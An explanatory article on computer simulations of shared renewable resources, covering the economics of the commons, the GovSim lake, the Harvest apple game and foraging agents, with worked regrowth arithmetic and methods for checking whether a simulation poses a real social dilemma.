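# What sustainable foraging simulations can and cannot show about cooperation

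## Shared resources that can run out, and why researchers simulate them

Sustainable foraging simulations are computer models in which several agents gather from one renewable resource, which regrows only if they leave enough of it behind. Economists, computer scientists and artificial life researchers use them to study when agents cooperate and when they exhaust the resource. The agents may follow a few fixed rules, learn by trial and error, or be language models that exchange messages before acting. The resource may be fish, apples, grass or plain tokens. People who share a fishing ground or a well face the same problem.

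### A lake with five fishers

Economists call a resource common-pool if it is hard to keep people from using it and each person's use leaves less for everyone else. The combination of these properties causes trouble. A weather forecast is hard to keep from people, but one person's use leaves just as much for others. A sandwich does get used up, but its owner can easily keep others from eating it.

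*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, five fishers take as much as they choose, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The fish in the lake are the stock, and the new fish each month are the regrowth. If each fisher takes ten tons from a full lake, the remaining 50 tons double to 100, so the fishers can take the same amount every month indefinitely.

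Now suppose one fisher takes 20 tons while the other four take ten each. Only 40 tons remain, and they double to 80. To refill the lake, the group must again leave 50 tons, so it has 30 to share that month, or six each. Over the two months, the greedy fisher catches 26 tons instead of 20, the others catch 16 each, and the group catches 90 instead of 100. The extra ten tons reduce the next month's stock by 20 tons, but the fisher who took them bears only four tons of that loss. A sole owner of the lake would bear all 20, and so would leave the fish in the water.

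If all five reason the same way and take 20 tons, the lake is empty after one month. Each has 20 tons but would have had 120 after a year of restraint. This is a social dilemma, because each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, give the general condition from economic theory. Users keep taking as long as each one's share of the damage is smaller than the gain from the next unit. In the lake, each user's share of the damage is four tons and the gain is ten.

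### Overuse predicted, restraint observed

The economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island, Canada, and found that lobster landings had stayed flat for years while the number of traps and fishermen climbed. He then argued in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation reflected the fact that the sea's resources are common property and yield no economic rent, meaning no income beyond the cost of fishing. A good fishing ground attracts another boat. Its skipper looks at what the average boat earns there and has no reason to care how much the new boat reduces everyone else's catch. Boats keep arriving until the average one barely breaks even.

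The ecologist Garrett Hardin popularized the idea in 1968 as "the tragedy of the commons", using the example of a pasture open to all. His later entry in Econlib's economics encyclopedia narrows the claim to an *unmanaged* commons, which he still expected to end in ruin without exception. In his account, one greedy user gains an advantage, the restrained users notice that they are losing out, and some of them give up their restraint to get a share before the resource runs out.

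Gordon and Hardin are often cited together, but they disagree about the cause of overuse. Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's essay conceptually flawed because it traces the problem to free will in a world of limited carrying capacity, and so leans towards coercive policies. Gordon blamed the lack of ownership. The difference matters for simulations because whoever builds one decides whether the agents can fence off a patch, obey an authority, or do neither.

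Many communities don't ruin their commons. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades collecting cases of fishers, irrigators and herders who had kept a shared resource going, often without help from a government. In one comparison of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had worked out informal rules about who could fish where and how. But where users are strangers who can't talk, and so can't agree on anything or enforce it, Ostrom and her colleagues found roughly the overuse that theory predicts.

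The question then became what makes the difference. This is hard to answer from field studies because two fisheries differ in their fish, boats, laws and family feuds all at once. In a laboratory experiment or computer simulation, a researcher can change one factor and hold the rest constant.

### From one number to a grid of tokens

The early laboratory games were simple. In the version that Ostrom built around 1990 with the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker, eight people each had only to divide a set of tokens between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared one whose return per token fell as the group put in more. The researchers wanted to see whether people overuse a commons as much as game theory predicts, and what changes when they can talk to each other. For this game, the theory predicts that selfish players will put a total of 64 tokens into the shared investment,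 although the group would earn the most with 36.

A game in which players choose only how much to harvest leaves out much of what fishers argue about. Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Matrix*, point out that the rules of long-lived fisheries mostly concern where, when and how to harvest, and seldom how much. Players in such a game can't take turns, keep to one side of the lake or wait for a patch to recover.

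From 2008 on, the sustainability researcher Marco Janssen, Ostrom and their colleagues therefore had people play something closer to a video game, in which they steered figures around a screen and earned money for the tokens they collected. CoMSES's *Token Foraging in a Commons Dilemma*, a computer model that imitates the players' behaviour, places four players on a 28-by-28 grid for four-minute rounds. The tokens grow back at a rate that depends on how many are left, and slowly enough that players must limit how many they take. The researchers wanted to know how space, time and the rules players chose for themselves affect the way people share.

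This realism made the number of possible situations far too large for standard game theory, so nobody could calculate any longer what selfish players should do. Perolat's group at the AI company DeepMind proposed instead to put self-interested learning programs in a similar world and observe what they learned to do. That world was the commons game, known in later work as Harvest.

### How a learning agent works

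At every step, an agent in the commons game sees a window of coloured squares that reaches 20 squares ahead and ten to either side. It then picks one of eight actions. It can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a "time-out beam" that removes any agent it hits from play for 25 steps. The agent is rewarded only for collecting apples. Nobody tells it that apples regrow, that they regrow faster when more apples are nearby, or that they stop regrowing once a patch is bare. After 1,000 steps the episode ends and the world resets with all its apples restored, but the agent keeps what it has learned.

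Perolat and colleagues trained their agents with Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run reward that will follow each action in the present situation. After each step, the program compares that estimate with the reward the agent received plus the network's estimate for the next situation, and adjusts the network to narrow the gap. At the start of training, the agent always acts at random. Later, it usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but still acts at random about one time in ten so that it also tries other actions.

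"Long-run" has an exact meaning here. The agent multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step it must wait, so that a stream of rewards is worth

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

In the commons game, γ is normally 0.99, so an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now. If γ is 0.9, it counts for less than 1/30,000 of an apple, and an agent has almost no reason to spare apples for that long.

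The agents are also independent learners. Each has its own network and its own reward, and treats the others as part of its environment. That environment keeps changing as the other agents learn, so the mathematical assumptions behind single-agent Q-learning no longer hold. No agent's reward includes the group's harvest, so any restraint that appears must have another source.

Neuro-evolution is another way to train networks, by breeding them instead of correcting their guesses. *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for the Sustainable Foraging Problem* (Payne, Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis, 2024) describes a version in which each agent carries 30 networks that start out random. At each step, the agent lets one of them choose the action, with better odds for those of higher fitness, and the reward updates that network's fitness. The program then selects two parents, blends their connection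 weights, adds some random changes and replaces the weakest of the 30 with the offspring. This version has no discount factor and no estimate of future rewards, so a network's success depends on immediate rewards. Episodic neuro-evolution instead judges a network by its total reward at the end of an episode, so a strategy that leaves the agent to starve halfway through can lose to one that uses resources more sparingly. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) removes episodes altogether. Its agents reproduce in a world that never resets, and a network spreads if the agents carrying it leave offspring.

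### Agents that die and agents that talk

Aishwaryaprajna and Peter Lewis introduced the sustainable foraging problem in 2023 to ask what kinds of cognition an agent needs to live sustainably. Their agents burn energy at every step and die when it runs out. Each agent forages either greedily, by gathering at every step, or moderately, by gathering only when its energy falls below a set level. Survival depends on moderation in the environment called the pasture, but not in the forest, where all agents survive, or in the desert, where none do.

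Payne and colleagues object to solutions in which agents learn over many episodes, because such an agent has to die repeatedly to discover that greed was a mistake, and a community that has emptied its sea cannot start over. They want agents that learn within a single life, before the stock is too depleted to recover.

A team at ETH Zürich and several other institutions followed in 2024 with GovSim, the simulation behind the lake with five fishers. Its agents are language models that read the rules in ordinary English. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. A run lasts at most twelve months. The same arithmetic applies in two other scenarios, a pasture shared by shepherds and a river that factory owners pollute. Unlike the agents in the commons game, these don't practise over thousands of episodes, so whatever they know about sharing comes from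 their earlier training. Piatti and colleagues wanted to know whether language models can keep cooperation going. They also had the much larger ambition of using such a society to test theories about people.

### Three uses of a simulation

Researchers can use a simulation to show that a mechanism is possible, to rank agents on a test, or to predict behaviour in the world. Evidence that is good enough for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

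The easiest claim for a simulation to support is that something is possible. Perolat and colleagues describe their approach as reductionist, and note that their agents can't bargain, build a consensus or appeal to an official. That simplicity is useful here, because if such agents sometimes keep the apples growing, then negotiation is not always necessary. The simulated world need not resemble a real orchard to support this claim, but the programmer must not have written the outcome in. The outcome must also recur when the run starts from different random numbers, and weaken when its supposed cause is removed, which is why the group also ran the game without the beam. A minority of cases can be enough to show that something is possible. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, nine of 50 evolved agents held back when food was plentiful,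 which shows that evolution can produce such foragers, but not how often it would do so in another world.

Some researchers use simulations to rank agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of scored games for learning agents, includes the commons game. One of its scenarios puts five agents under test beside two bots that harvest without restraint and are quick to use the beam. The five do well only if they spare the apples themselves and also keep the bots off the patches. A fair ranking doesn't require the agents to resemble human beings, but it does require enough runs to tell them apart and a score that measures the ability it is named after. GovSim is weak on both counts. Its two best models in 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, kept the resource alive in eight and seven of 15 runs, respectively. The models also did better with the lake than with the pasture or the river, although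 all three use the same arithmetic, so the score depends partly on how well a model follows the story.

Prediction is the hardest use of these simulations, and the one people usually have in mind when they draw lessons for real fisheries. Hertz and colleagues suggest starting with a simulated world in which both people and learning agents can play, so that researchers can derive a forecast from the agents and check it against the people. Even if the forecast proved correct, it would only have been tested in a game. Forecasting an actual fishery also requires measurements of that fishery. Gordon hoped that managers would one day use his 1954 equations, but a year later he conceded that they were not yet practical. They required the size of the fish population before any fishing and the rate at which catches reduced it, and he had no estimate of either.

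## How the resource regrows and when restraint is needed

The builder of a simulation writes the rule for how fast the resource regrows, whereas a fishery manager has to estimate the rate. That rule determines how much the agents can take indefinitely and how long they can keep taking more than that. In all the simulations below, the amount that regrows depends on the amount left behind. If new items instead arrived at the same rate however few were left, agents wouldn't need to hold back to protect later supply.

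### Forest, pasture and desert

In the sustainable foraging problem, the stock grows by a fixed percentage at each step, and the three environments differ in how that growth compares with what the agents consume. In the forest, regrowth keeps up even if everyone gathers constantly, so no restraint is needed. In the pasture, regrowth covers what the agents need to survive but not constant gathering, so the stock lasts only if they hold back. In the desert, regrowth doesn't cover even what they need to survive, so restraint only delays depletion.

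Payne and colleagues simulated a pasture that starts with 500 units per agent and grows by 0.5% at each step. An agent starts with 100 units of energy, burns 2 per step and can gather up to 5. A moderate agent gathers only when its energy drops to 50. The researchers did 30 runs of 1,000 steps each with a greedy agent and a moderate one, each alone in its own pasture. The moderate agent gathered no more than the pasture could regrow, while the greedy one emptied its pasture and starved.

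The paper doesn't do the sums behind this result, but its parameters are enough to do them, assuming that nothing caps the growth of the stock. If an agent takes h units at each step, then

next stock = 1.005 × stock − h

and the stock holds steady only when it equals h/0.005. Constant gathering (h = 5) therefore needs a stock of 1,000 units, and bare survival (h = 2) needs 400. The agent starts with 500, which is enough to live on but only half of what greed requires.

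A stock below the required level shrinks slowly at first and then faster, because the shortfall grows by 0.5% per step. If gathering stays constant, the stock after t steps is 1,000 − 500 × 1.005ᵗ. It reaches zero when 1.005ᵗ = 2, at about step 139.

| Step | Stock per agent | Greedy agent's energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 100 |
| 37 | 399 | 211 |
| 109 | 139 | 427 |
| 139 | 0 | 517 |
| 397 | 0 | 0 |

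At step 37, the stock drops below 400, and regrowth can no longer replace the 2 units the agent needs each step. The agent can still let the stock recover by living on its stored energy. If it stops gathering at step 109, its 427 units of energy last 213 steps, while the stock grows from 139 to about 402. The agent can then take 2 units per step indefinitely. If it stops one step later, the stock reaches only 393 before the stored energy runs out, then starts to shrink again. An agent that switches to the moderate rule must do so by about step 103, because that rule makes it resume gathering while it still has 50 units of energy.

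At the point of no return, the agent has more than four times the energy it started with, and even if it keeps gathering, it will live for almost 290 more steps. It can't detect the problem from its own condition. It would have to watch the stock and know or guess how fast the stock grows.

These calculations also make it harder to separate greedy from moderate foraging. In later runs, Payne's group let agents choose among energy thresholds of 30, 50, 80 and 50,000. No agent could store 50,000 units, so that option amounts to greed. The other three lead to the same long-run consumption of 2 units per step, because an agent near its threshold only replaces the energy it burns. They differ in how much energy the agent keeps in reserve. With these parameters, even a threshold of 200 would be sustainable but 220 would not, because at 200 the agent would finish hoarding while the stock was still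 above 400.

If growth really has no cap, the need for restraint eventually ends. A moderate agent lives on its starting energy for the first 25 steps and then takes 2 units per step on average, which is less than the pasture produces. The surplus compounds, and after about 280 steps the stock passes 1,000 units. The pasture has then become a forest, where the agent can gather constantly without harm. Any cap below 1,000 units per agent would make the dilemma last for the whole run.

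### How many agents a pasture can feed

Ten agents share 5,000 units, or 500 each, and this stock produces 25 new units in the first step. Five greedy agents would take exactly 25, so a group of five is at the boundary of the forest. Ten greedy agents would take 50, but ten frugal ones need only 20, so a group of ten is in the pasture. Thirteen agents need 26 units just to live, so a group of thirteen seems to be in a desert.

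A group of 13 is not quite in a desert, because the agents start with some energy. If all 13 gather nothing for the first 50 steps, the stock grows to about 6,400 units, enough to feed 16 agents indefinitely. On these assumptions, the true desert begins at 17 agents. The two ways of counting give different answers for groups of 13 to 16, in which everyone can live, but only by fasting at the start.

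The group of ten can sustain the stock even if two of its agents are greedy. Once the eight moderate agents start to gather, the group uses 26 units per step, which the stock can supply because it has had 25 steps to grow. With three greedy agents, the group needs 29 units per step, which is more than the stock can supply, so the stock runs down.

Payne and colleagues note that changing the number of agents can turn one environment into another. If five of the ten agents moved away at the start, the other five would be in a forest. Under these rules, deaths come too late to have the same effect. Any agent whose energy falls below its threshold gathers, so no agent starves while there is food to gather. Agents start dying only after the stock is exhausted, and it can't regrow then because regrowth multiplies whatever is left by 1.005.

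### Apples that need neighbours

In Perolat and colleagues' commons game, the probability that an apple regrows in an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. The probability per step is zero with no apples nearby, 0.01 with one or two, 0.05 with three or four, and 0.1 with five or more. The average wait for a new apple is therefore 100 steps with one or two apples nearby and ten steps with five or more.

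The table gives the rate at which new apples appear in a patch of five apple spots, arranged in a plus sign and far from any others. Each spot is within two squares of the other four. The rates are calculated from the probabilities in the 2017 game and from those in *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of test environments that includes a version of the same game. The *SocialJax* probabilities are 0.001 with one apple nearby, 0.005 with two and 0.025 with three or more.

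| Apples left hanging | New apples per 100 steps, 2017 rule | New apples per 100 steps, 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy under either rule is to leave three apples hanging and eat each new one as it appears. An agent that eats one of the three gains an apple immediately but cuts the rate of regrowth by 70%. If only one apple is left, the plus sign produces its next apple after about 25 steps on average in the 2017 game, but after about 250 in *SocialJax*. An episode of 1,000 steps therefore leaves time for many recoveries in the 2017 game and hardly any in *SocialJax*. Results from "Harvest" can't be compared without checking which regrowth probabilities the researchers used. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) supports an earlier finding that the number of apples and how fast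 they regrow affect whether Harvest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

Regrowth also depends on how the trees are laid out. Where they stand close together, an emptied spot can refill from a surviving apple two squares away, and the new apple can then reseed spots further in. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, prevented patches from reseeding each other. In their variant, HarvestPatch, every apple lies within the regrowth radius of all the others in its patch and outside the radius of every other patch. Once agents eat the last apple in a patch, nothing regrows there for the rest of the episode, however many apples the other patches have. The researchers call the last apple in a patch "endangered", and a group can harvest indefinitely if nobody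 ever eats one.

To show restraint in the foraging problem, an agent has to compare a stock with a growth rate. In HarvestPatch, it can instead look at the patch in front of it and leave the last apple, because a patch with one apple left will eventually grow back in full. A mistake also does less damage, since it destroys only one patch. According to *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), the version of Commons Harvest in the Melting Pot collection has six patches for seven agents, so the group can lose a patch and still have five.

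*OpenSocialJax* (2026) loosens the rule again. Its apples ripen, over-ripen and rot. After an agent eats an apple, its spot needs living neighbours to regrow one, and the speed depends on the eaten apple's colour and ripeness. If the apple rots instead, the spot grows a new one even without living neighbours. The last apple in a patch can therefore rot without killing the patch, so agents have a reason to consider which apples they eat as well as how many.

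### A lake that doubles every month

A stock that grows by 0.5% per step takes 139 steps to double, while the fish in GovSim double in a month. Agents can overfish the lake quickly, but it also recovers quickly. With five tons left, it would be full again after five months without fishing. Below five tons, the stock counts as collapsed and nobody can catch any more fish.

Piatti and colleagues define the sustainability threshold as the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's. Since the remaining fish double, the threshold is always half the current stock, or 50 tons for a full lake and 20 tons for a lake that is down to 40. This is a modest standard, because a group that takes 20 tons every month from a 40-ton lake stays within the threshold and never runs out of fish, but catches only two-fifths of what a full lake would yield.

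Because the remaining stock doubles each month, a fixed catch can also empty the lake after one small mistake. Suppose the five fishers each take ten tons a month from a full lake, except that one takes 11 in the first month. The lake then refills to 98 tons instead of 100. If everyone takes ten tons from then on, the following months start with 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36 tons. The shortfall doubles every month, and in the seventh month the fishers want 50 tons but only 36 are left. A fixed quota that exactly matches the best yield leaves no margin for error, so agents must adjust their catch to the stock or start with a lower quota.

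Later researchers have mostly kept this rule and changed other parts of the simulation. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses the same doubling, ceiling and floor but removes the agents' conversations. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents share a pool of 120 dollars that collapses at 12 dollars. This floor is the smallest unit an agent can extract, three dollars, multiplied by the number of agents. That calculation would not explain why a fish population collapses at a particular level.

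In GovSim as Piatti's group built it, the agents need no minimum catch, so they can always save the lake by taking less. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, adds living costs. Each of his five agents needs seven units per round, or 35 in all, and an agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings drops out permanently. Rehm then varies how much the lake can hold. At a capacity of 100, the sustainable catch is 50, which is 15 more than the group needs. In a second setting, the capacity declines to 65 and the sustainable catch to 32.5. This is less than the group needs, but the surplus from the early rounds exactly covers the shortfall if the agents save it. In a third setting, the capacity declines to 56 and the sustainable catch to 28.

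Five agents can't live on 28 units without outside reserves, but four can, with nothing to spare. Losing one agent can therefore make the group sustainable. Deaths couldn't do this in the foraging problem, but it works here because agents can leave while there are still fish in the lake. Rehm's simulation lets the agents vote on whether to expel someone.

### Growth that peaks at half capacity

Real populations don't grow by a constant percentage until they hit a ceiling. They slow down as they get crowded. The usual formula for this is logistic growth:

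new growth = r × stock × (1 − stock/K)

Here K is the carrying capacity, the largest stock the environment can support, and r is the growth rate when the stock is small. Growth is low when few fish are left to breed, peaks when the stock is at half of capacity, and is low again when the lake is nearly full. The fisheries biologist Milner Schaefer built this curve into fishery models in 1954, and fisheries scientists call the peak the maximum sustainable yield. GovSim uses a similar curve with straight sides. Its growth equals the number of fish left or the unused capacity, whichever is smaller, so it also peaks at half of capacity.

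Suppose that K is 100 and r is 0.4, so that growth peaks at 10 units per step. A constant harvest of 7.5 matches growth at two stock levels, 75 and 25. With that harvest, a stock above 25 moves towards 75 and stays there, while a stock below 25 shrinks to nothing. A stock of 20 can still recover if the group cuts its harvest enough. If the harvest stays above 10, the stock shrinks to nothing from any starting level.

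A logistic resource recovers from small errors, unlike the uncapped pasture in the foraging problem, where a small shortfall under a constant harvest keeps growing. A logistic stock of 70 grows back to 75 with no change in behaviour. GovSim's lake also recovers if the fixed quota is below the best yield. At 40 tons a month, a stock of 90 falls to 50 after the harvest, then doubles to 100. An agent that learns or plans with a logistic resource needs to be only roughly right, as long as it keeps the stock above the level where growth is fastest.

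Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues used this curve to find where overuse begins in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026). They put four copies of a language model in charge of four households that draw on a shared energy reserve with logistic regrowth. They kept demand fixed and changed only the growth rate. When demand was no higher than peak regrowth, the average reserve stayed at or above the level at which it grows fastest. When demand was 10% or 20% above the peak, all three models they tested drew the reserve below that level. In the 20% case, the average fell below it between rounds five and seven.

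In the scarce conditions, households could cut some of their demand and store energy privately, and the researchers' calculations showed that a sustainable path existed. But if the experiment had covered only the abundant conditions, the models would have appeared to be protecting a reserve that ordinary use didn't threaten. Success in a commons simulation means little unless we know how demand compares with peak regrowth.

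*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines logistic growth with a different harvesting rule. In each round, a player takes either a full equal share of the current stock or half of that share. If everyone takes half, regrowth fully replaces the harvest. If everyone takes a full share, the stock is gone after one round and never regrows.

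Between these extremes, their formula implies that the outcome depends only on the proportion of players who hold back. If more than two-thirds do, the stock settles at a positive level. At 80%, that level is 62.5% of capacity. At 60%, the stock shrinks towards zero by at least a tenth per round but never reaches it, because the players take a fraction of whatever is left. If all the players then start holding back, a tiny stock grows by almost half in each round. The stock can therefore recover from any level above zero, and it reaches zero only if no player holds back in a round. The game thus offers little evidence about resources that fail at a low but positive level.

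### Two limits for a fishery

The model in Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, is closer to the ones fisheries economists use. Each of N boats chooses how much effort to put in, up to a maximum E. The catch depends on effort and also on the stock, because fish are harder to find when there are fewer of them. If x fish remain after the harvest, the next stock is

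x × exp(r(1 − x/K))

where K is now the level at which an unfished stock settles. The researchers asked what happens if every boat always fishes at full effort, and derived two critical values of K.

At full effort, the fleet takes a share a = NE/(2K) of the fish in each step. When the stock is nearly empty, crowding no longer matters, so the fish that remain multiply by eʳ. The stock can climb back from near zero only if (1 − a)eʳ is greater than 1. Solving for K gives the limit of sustainable harvesting:

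K = eʳNE / (2(eʳ − 1))

Above this value, even a fleet at full effort can't wipe out the fish. The limit of immediate depletion is the value at which the fleet takes everything in one step, so that a = 1:

K = NE/2

With r = 1 and E = 1, as in the experiments, the upper limit is about 0.79 units of fish per boat and the lower limit is 0.5. For 64 boats, the limits are 50.6 and 32 units. Constant full effort destroys the fishery gradually between the two limits and in a single step below the lower one.

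Fishers can still gain a great deal from restraint when K is just above the upper limit, so that limit does not correspond to the edge of the forest, where a greedy agent loses nothing by its greed. If K is 5% above the limit, the fish survive full effort, but the formulas put the steady catch at little more than a third of the best steady catch, because a thin stock yields poor catches. The lower limit does not correspond to the edge of the desert either.

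Below the lower limit, the task is still possible. The boats need no minimum catch to keep operating, so any fleet that fishes lightly enough can continue indefinitely. But this is hard to learn by trial and error, because a single step in which all the agents try full effort ends the episode. Danassis and colleagues treat a stock below 0.0001 as depleted, since under their rule a fishery in gradual decline would otherwise never reach zero.

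They also used the upper limit to scale the difficulty, setting K between 0.2 and 1.2 times that limit. Because the limit rises in proportion to the number of boats, a given multiple means the same scarcity per boat in a small fleet as in a large one. But even with a shared signal that let the learning agents take turns, groups of 64 failed to sustain the fishery at every setting up to 0.8, while groups of eight sustained it from 0.4.

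## How to check that a simulation poses a social dilemma, and how to score it

Before drawing conclusions about cooperation, a researcher has to show that the agents' interests conflict and that the agents are competent enough for the conflict to matter. In Danassis, Erden and Faltings's simulated fishery, 64 boats kept emptying the sea. They may have done so because each gained by overfishing, or because they failed to learn a task that one bad step can end. The fish run out in both cases, so the depletion alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

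### One agent with the resource to itself

The simplest check is to run the simulation with a single agent. If one agent sustains the resource but a group of such agents exhausts it, the cause is social. If the lone agent also exhausts it, the group's failure may have nothing to do with selfishness. Perolat and colleagues ran this control for the commons game. Alone on a small map, their learning agent came close to the best possible harvesting route and left enough apples for the supply to regrow.

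This control is informative only if a lone agent can exhaust the resource. On the small map, even one agent moving at random sometimes eats every apple. The researchers designed a much larger map that several agents could easily exhaust but one couldn't, so a lone agent would have passed the test there without any restraint. But their lone agent and their groups of twelve played on different maps, so the comparison changes both the number of agents and the map.

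In the sustainable foraging problem, Payne and colleagues' greedy agent starved in a pasture of its own. Nobody else could have taken what it spared, so its problem was a lack of foresight. (An owner who discounts the future heavily enough may also run a resource down on purpose, so the lone agent needs the same discount factor as the group.)

Piatti and colleagues, who created GovSim, came close to such a control. They gave each language model 150 separate problems in which it chose a catch without interacting with a group, and no model chose sustainably more than 30% of the time. Differences in accuracy on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in how long the models' groups survived. Many of the weaker models probably emptied the lake because they didn't understand how it worked. A full control would give one model the lake to itself for twelve months.

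Another approach is to test the same agent with different companions. In *OpenSocialJax*, a team of five copies of Claude Opus 5.5 waited for apples to regrow and kept the orchard alive much longer than other models' teams did, though not for a full trial. When one copy was grouped with four other models, it stripped the trees as fast as they did, and it wrote in its notes that the apples it spared mostly went to others. Not knowing how to wait can't explain this change, because Claude had waited when playing with its copies.

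### What a spared fish is worth

In a simple simulation, a researcher can find the conflict by arithmetic. A ton spared in GovSim's lake becomes two, of which one of five equal users gets back 0.4. In general, if a spared unit grows to g units and N users share them equally, it is worth g to the group and g/N to the user who spared it. Without discounting, their interests conflict when

1 < g < N

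In the lake, g is 2, so two fishers break even and three or more have a conflict. Once the fishers leave 50 tons, sparing another ton adds nothing, because the lake can't hold more than 100. In the last month, sparing a ton benefits nobody.

When the resource grows slowly, users wait longer to gain from sparing a unit. A spared unit in the foraging pasture grows by 0.5% per step, so a sole owner gains a little immediately. One of ten equal users, who receives a tenth of it, gains only after the unit has grown tenfold. That takes 462 steps, during which the other nine must leave it alone.

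The assumption of equal shares matters because restraint is against a fisher's interest only to the extent that other users catch more when there are more fish. If the other four fishers catch ten tons each month however many fish there are, whoever spares a ton can catch both resulting tons, as a sole owner could.

*Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) describes a simulation in which this calculation gives zero. The simulation put 540 language-model agents into groups of four, each group drawing on a shared stock, in a set-up adapted from GovSim. But the program granted every request in full, even when the stock couldn't cover it, and partly refilled the stock whenever it ran out. No agent's harvest could affect the others, so neither the agent nor the group could gain anything from restraint.

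The agents held back anyway. When the researchers asked how much each would take given what others took, none of the 540 described a policy of taking the maximum. In one condition, agents had to average at least 13.75 units per period to stay solvent, and 22% to 32% of them went bankrupt, depending on the model. This restraint would look like exemplary cooperation if the researchers hadn't explained the flaw. They suggest, but don't claim to have proved, that the agents responded to the dilemma described in the prompt instead of the payoffs in the program. A quick check for this flaw is to change one agent's harvest and see whether any other agent's reward changes.

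### Schelling diagrams

In a spatial game such as Harvest, the value of a spared apple depends on where it is and who is nearby, so no single g describes the game. Researchers instead classify behaviour as cooperating or defecting and run the game with different numbers of cooperators and defectors. A Schelling diagram plots what one agent earns from each choice against the number of *other* agents who cooperate. Wherever the defection curve is higher, the agent earns more by defecting.

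In a small example based on GovSim's lake, each of the five fishers follows one of two fixed rules. A moderate fisher catches a tenth of the fish in the lake each month, and a greedy one catches a fifth. If k fishers are moderate, the stock is multiplied by k/5 each month. Fishing ends when the stock falls below five tons. The table gives one fisher's total catch in tons.

| Other fishers who are moderate | Moderate, 6 months | Greedy, 6 months | Moderate, 12 months | Greedy, 12 months |
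|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 24.0 | 16.2 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 23.8 | 32.5 | 23.8 | 32.5 |
| 3 | 36.9 | 47.7 | 46.6 | 47.7 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 73.8 | 120.0 | 93.1 |

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the conditions for a social dilemma with any number of players. When all cooperate, each agent must earn more than it would if all defected, and more than it would as the only cooperator. An agent must also earn more by defecting than by cooperating either when few others cooperate (termed "fear") or when many do (termed "greed").

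The six-month lake meets all of these conditions. Each fisher catches 60 tons if all five are moderate and 20 if all are greedy, while a fisher who is the only moderate one catches 12. In every row, a fisher catches more by being greedy, so the only stable outcome is for all five to be greedy.

Over twelve months, the bottom row reverses. A single greedy fisher among four moderates depletes the lake so much that he catches 93 tons instead of the 120 he would catch by being moderate. Two outcomes are now stable, everyone moderate and everyone greedy. Hughes and colleagues would still call this a dilemma because of fear, since a fisher who expects the others to be greedy does better by being greedy too. But nobody gains by cheating a group that is already moderate, so the fishers need only trust each other.

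The table also shows what *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls the minimum viable coalition size, the smallest number of cooperators who each do better than they would if everyone defected. Here it is three, because moderate fishers catch 23.8 tons each when there are three of them and 16.2 when there are two, compared with 20 each in an all-greedy group.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) instead uses a single number, the price of anarchy, usually defined as the best possible total divided by the total in the worst stable outcome. A value above 1 indicates a dilemma. For the six-month lake, with only these two rules available, the price of anarchy is 300/100, or 3.

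Deciding what counts as cooperation is the hard part. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), which defined these dilemmas for two players, notes that cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off. For Harvest, Hughes and colleagues created cooperators by changing the game so that some agents couldn't gather apples where few were left. The *OpenSocialJax* team instead told some copies of GPT-6-Luna to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. In the harvesting game, the selfish copies earned more regardless of how many of their companions were cooperators. But an agent told to care about the group may still not know how to avoid overharvesting, so this result reflects the effect of the instruction more than the effect of restraint.

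*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) based its diagram on human play in Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. Players averaged about 372 apples when all cooperated and 110 when all defected. Nobody assigned players to cooperate or defect, so differences in skill may explain part of any gap between cooperators and defectors in the same group.

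A diagram can therefore be used to judge only the two kinds of behaviour it compares. The diagrams in Perolat and colleagues' main analysis compare agents that use the time-out beam with agents that don't, so they don't show whether sparing apples increases an agent's reward. A single diagram also requires the agents to be alike. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) requires that each player be tempted to defect, and unequal players need separate curves because an average could hide a player who has no reason to defect.

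### When agents can answer overuse

In these diagrams, each agent chooses its policy once, before play begins. If agents can see overuse and respond to it, selfish agents may have good reason to take less.

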